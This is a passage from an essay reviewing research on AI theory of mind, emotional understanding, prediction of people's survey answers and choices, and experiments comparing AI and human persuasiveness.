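| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

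Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering but one of the worst of the larger models at acting. GPT-5 was slightly worse than the other large models at answering but far better at acting. It was the only model with a higher success rate than the 40 human participants, who did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can use theory of mind as well as ordinary people do, but the test world was very simple. The characters always went where the model sent them, and they had no desires or feelings. The human participants were paid volunteers recruited online, not experts in manipulating others, and they used a click-and-drag display. Slater and colleagues emphasise that the models' success varied more than people's did between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. But for GPT-5 the typical variation on false-belief tasks was only about 4 percentage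 points, compared with 2 for people, and with 88 tasks in each setting, chance could account for much of it.

### Tests of emotional understanding

Understanding how somebody feels is a different skill from keeping track of who knows what. In 2025 Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six language models five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence. A typical question describes a situation at work or at home and asks what the person is probably feeling, or which of several responses would be most effective. The models answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56 per cent for the people who took the tests when they were developed. GPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult for people as the originals.

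The comparison is with average test-takers, so it does not show that the models understand emotions better than the best human judges. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what makes emotions difficult to understand in practice, because the question writer has already decided which details matter. At lunch, nobody tells Tom's colleagues that Ruth has just got divorced, that she laughed less than usual and that these facts are connected. They first have to notice that something is wrong.

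A list of answers also lets a model recognise a good response that it might not have come up with. For example, it might correctly choose speaking to Ruth privately, but send her a long, cheerful message about resilience when it has to write to her. Because psychologists often decide which answers are correct by consulting experts or averaging many people's opinions, a model can do well by knowing what people generally consider appropriate. This knowledge is useful, but it does not include what Ruth in particular would want.

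In people, a high score predicts at least some of these other abilities, because the same person who answers the questions also notices faces and writes messages. Nobody has shown that a model's score predicts them too, so Riemer and colleagues' objection also applies here.

### How predictable people are

Predicting the reactions of real people is a more direct test, but even a perfect judge would get some wrong, because people do not always react the same way twice. Suppose Ruth answers 100 yes-or-no questions about her opinions, and two weeks later she gives the same answer to 80 of them. A friend predicts 60 of her answers correctly, and a model predicts 68. Researchers often divide such scores by the self-consistency ceiling, the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers. The model then scores 68/80, or 0.85, and the friend scores 60/80, or 0.75.

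This result sounds less impressive if a stranger could get 55 answers right by always giving the most common one. Ruth's own earlier answers predict 80, which is 25 more than the stranger gets. The model gets 13 more than the stranger and the friend gets 5 more, so by this measure the model is about halfway from knowing nothing about Ruth to predicting her as well as her earlier answers do.

The ceiling is not a strict limit either, because someone might predict Ruth's answers more often than she repeats them. Suppose Ruth prefers one answer to each question and gives it with probability *p*. She repeats herself with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.8 when *p* is about 0.89, so someone who knew all her preferences could predict her answers 89 per cent of the time. If, instead, she is certain about 60 of the questions and answers the other 40 as if by tossing a coin, she will still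 repeat 80 answers on average, but nobody can be expected to predict more than 80. The true limit is somewhere between 80 and 89 per cent, and two sets of answers are not enough to determine where.

### Predicting a particular person

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could predict real people's survey answers. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. GPT-4o then used each person's transcript to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. It was right about 69 per cent of the time. The participants repeated about 81 per cent of their own answers two weeks later, so the model's accuracy was about 85 per cent of the participants' own consistency.

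Given only a person's age, sex, race and political views, the model scored 0.71, so two hours of conversation added 0.14. It scored 0.66 on behaviour in economic games, in which people decide how to share money or whether to trust each other, but that score is a ratio of correlations and isn't directly comparable. The researchers did not ask the participants' friends to make the same predictions, so the experiment cannot show whether the model predicted these people better than a human judge would have.

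A larger series of tests gave weaker results. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of American survey participants by giving a language model each person's answers to hundreds of questions. They compared the twins with the participants in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2.

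These two figures are compatible because accuracy on a rating scale includes partial credit for close answers. If nearly everybody rates a product 3 or 4 out of 5, a twin that always answers 4 is quite accurate, even without any information about individuals. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers distinguish people who like the product more from those who like it less. A correlation of 0.2 means that the twins' answers accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences between people. The detailed information improved the correlation, but the twins were no more accurate than a model given only each person's demographic group.

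Friends and spouses rarely take part in these experiments. In a 2015 study that did include them, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used a simple statistical formula, not a language model, to predict people's scores on a personality questionnaire from the pages they had liked on Facebook. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's own scores, while judgements by friends and relatives averaged 0.49. The formula needed about 10 likes to do better than a colleague, 70 to do better than a friend and 300 to do better than a spouse.

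This result is superhuman in a sense, and the formula that achieved it doesn't represent beliefs or feelings. But a personality score is an average of many answers about how someone usually behaves. Ruth's husband may be worse than the formula at estimating how extraverted she is, but much better at predicting what she will do when Tom makes his joke.

An even earlier system, described by Will Hill and colleagues in 1995, recommended films by comparing a person's ratings with other people's. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.62 with the ratings people went on to give, compared with 0.22 for professional critics' ratings. When some of the users rated the same films again six weeks later, their new ratings had a correlation of about 0.83 with their earlier ones. The system's accuracy was therefore already a good part of the way to the ceiling set by people's own consistency. Like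 the software that predicted which jokes people would find funny, it needed a lot of ratings but did not need general intelligence.

### Predicting people in general

Predicting a group's average behavior is much easier than predicting one person's, because individual quirks partly cancel out. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and it did at least as well as human forecasters. The correlation was no lower for unpublished experiments, so the model could not simply have remembered the results.

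Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. It is a version of Llama trained on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments, on subjects such as gambling and memory. In almost every case, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from their earlier ones better than models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiment. It also did well with people whose data was not used to train it.

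Critics of Centaur doubt that it works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and could react within a millisecond if asked to. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some experiments with an order to press the same key every time. In some of these, Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. As with Ullman's transparent bag, the model's predictions fit a familiar experiment but did not account for a crucial change. Centaur may be useful for familiar experiments, where its predictions are very good. But it is not good evidence of a general understanding of people, which would have to include their ability to follow instructions and the limits of their memory.

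A fair test of strongly superhuman theory of mind would compare how well models, the participants' friends and people with a proven talent for judging others predict the same participants' reactions to unfamiliar events. It would also measure how consistent the participants are, since that limits how accurate any prediction can be. So far, most studies that measure this limit have left out friends, and those that include friends have mostly measured personality or taste.

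### Out-persuading the experts

Persuading people might seem to require understanding them, and AI systems have clearly surpassed human experts at persuasion, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, exchanged messages about it for about 14 minutes with a persuader, without being told whether it was a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

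The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions on a 0–100 scale, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

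| Persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

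When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so Ruth's sister might persuade Ruth better than any of them.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. It produced an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI wait as long and write as little as a debater, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and people found it more human. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked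 about as well as accurate ones. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why making more claims is more persuasive. One possibility is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular listener cares about. If so, making many claims substitutes for theory of mind, since somebody who understood the listener well could have made only that argument. At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, which is remarkable but not superhuman.

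### Whether persuasion requires theory of mind

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment that separates persuading people from understanding them. In a game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target knows only part of what each proposal would do. If the persuader reveals two particular facts, the target should choose the persuader's favourite, but revealing everything makes a different proposal look best. The persuader therefore has to know what the target already knows and wants. In half of the games, the persuader could see this information, and in the other half, the persuader had to ask for it.

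The first target was a program that chose strictly according to its preferences, ignored rhetoric and volunteered no information. The second was a person playing the same role with preferences the researchers assigned. The third was a person with their own opinions. The table shows the percentage of games won by human persuaders and by o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Target | Target's knowledge and wishes | o3 | People |
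|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6 | 29 |
| Program | Shown | 65 | 22 |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51 | 34 |
| Person playing a role | Shown | 66 | 35 |
| Person with own opinions | Hidden | 43 | 37 |
| Person with own opinions | Shown | 94 | 54 |

When the information was hidden, o3 did no better than chance at persuading the program. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. Yet it persuaded human role-players in about half of the games, while asking them almost nothing. The program would hardly ever have accepted the case that persuaded these people.

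The role-players never made a choice that served their assigned preferences worse than the program's choice would have, so the result does not show that humans are gullible. They often did better, partly because they volunteered what they wanted to know, which made up for o3's failure to ask. They may also have been willing to do the persuader a favour when it didn't conflict with their own preferences.

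Moore and colleagues conclude that persuading people does not require the ability to find out what they think and plan accordingly. Some of their samples are small; the 94 per cent figure, for example, comes from only 18 games. They also acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program because it plans poorly in general, or because the program was so unhelpful in conversation. Their conclusion still fits the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues and the example of Steve and the blinking red light, in which a machine increased his donations without knowing why he gave.

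Gurney (2026) argues in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* that success with people, even superhuman success, is weak evidence of theory of mind unless the task was impossible without it. For example, very simple programs that evolve alongside each other can learn to cooperate and fight, but nobody would credit them with theory of mind. Thinking about what others think can even do harm in simple situations, where the effort is wasted.

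### Whether social skill rises with general ability

In most of these experiments, newer and more capable models did better. The oldest models Kosinski tested solved none of his tasks. In Slater and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic's two small older models almost never produced a false belief, while its larger, newer ones did so in more than a third of tasks. Models' scores on Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench (2023), which has them rate how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel various emotions, had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning also tended to rise together across 591 language models, as they do in people, though none of the tests was designed to measure social understanding.

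Social and general scores can be highly correlated even if neither ability produces the other. Children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Training a larger model on more text likewise improves many abilities at once. All of these tests also require careful reading, so a model that reads poorly will fail tests on both emotions and chemistry for the same reason.

There are also exceptions. In Saxena and colleagues' experiment, Qwen-2.5-7B did better than the much larger GPT-oss-20B on all four tests before receiving any help. Slater and colleagues' leading models differed most when the models had to act, and their question-answering scores would not have predicted which one would do best. Riemer and colleagues' reasoning model played much better than the others but predicted much worse. Social skill seems to rise with general ability when researchers measure it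 with written questions, but less regularly with other measures.

The level of performance matters more than the correlation in judging whether reacting as a human would is one of the last abilities AI will gain, because two abilities can improve together while one stays far behind. GPT-5 did better than ordinary people on Slater and colleagues' theory of mind tasks while it still lacked long-term memory storage, so theory of mind is unlikely to hold machines back longest.

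The second position is that a first general intelligence need not understand people. That possibility has not been ruled out, because models trained on human writing cannot show whether a machine that learned in some other way would need to understand people. But the evidence so far counts against the position as a forecast, since the most general systems are also among the best at answering questions about people.

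The third position requires only ordinary social understanding, and whether a model meets that bar depends on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably pass a test made up only of questions but fail one based on its actions. GPT-5 would do well on both, at least when everyone in the test scenario goes where they are told. The theory-of-mind experiments have mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.
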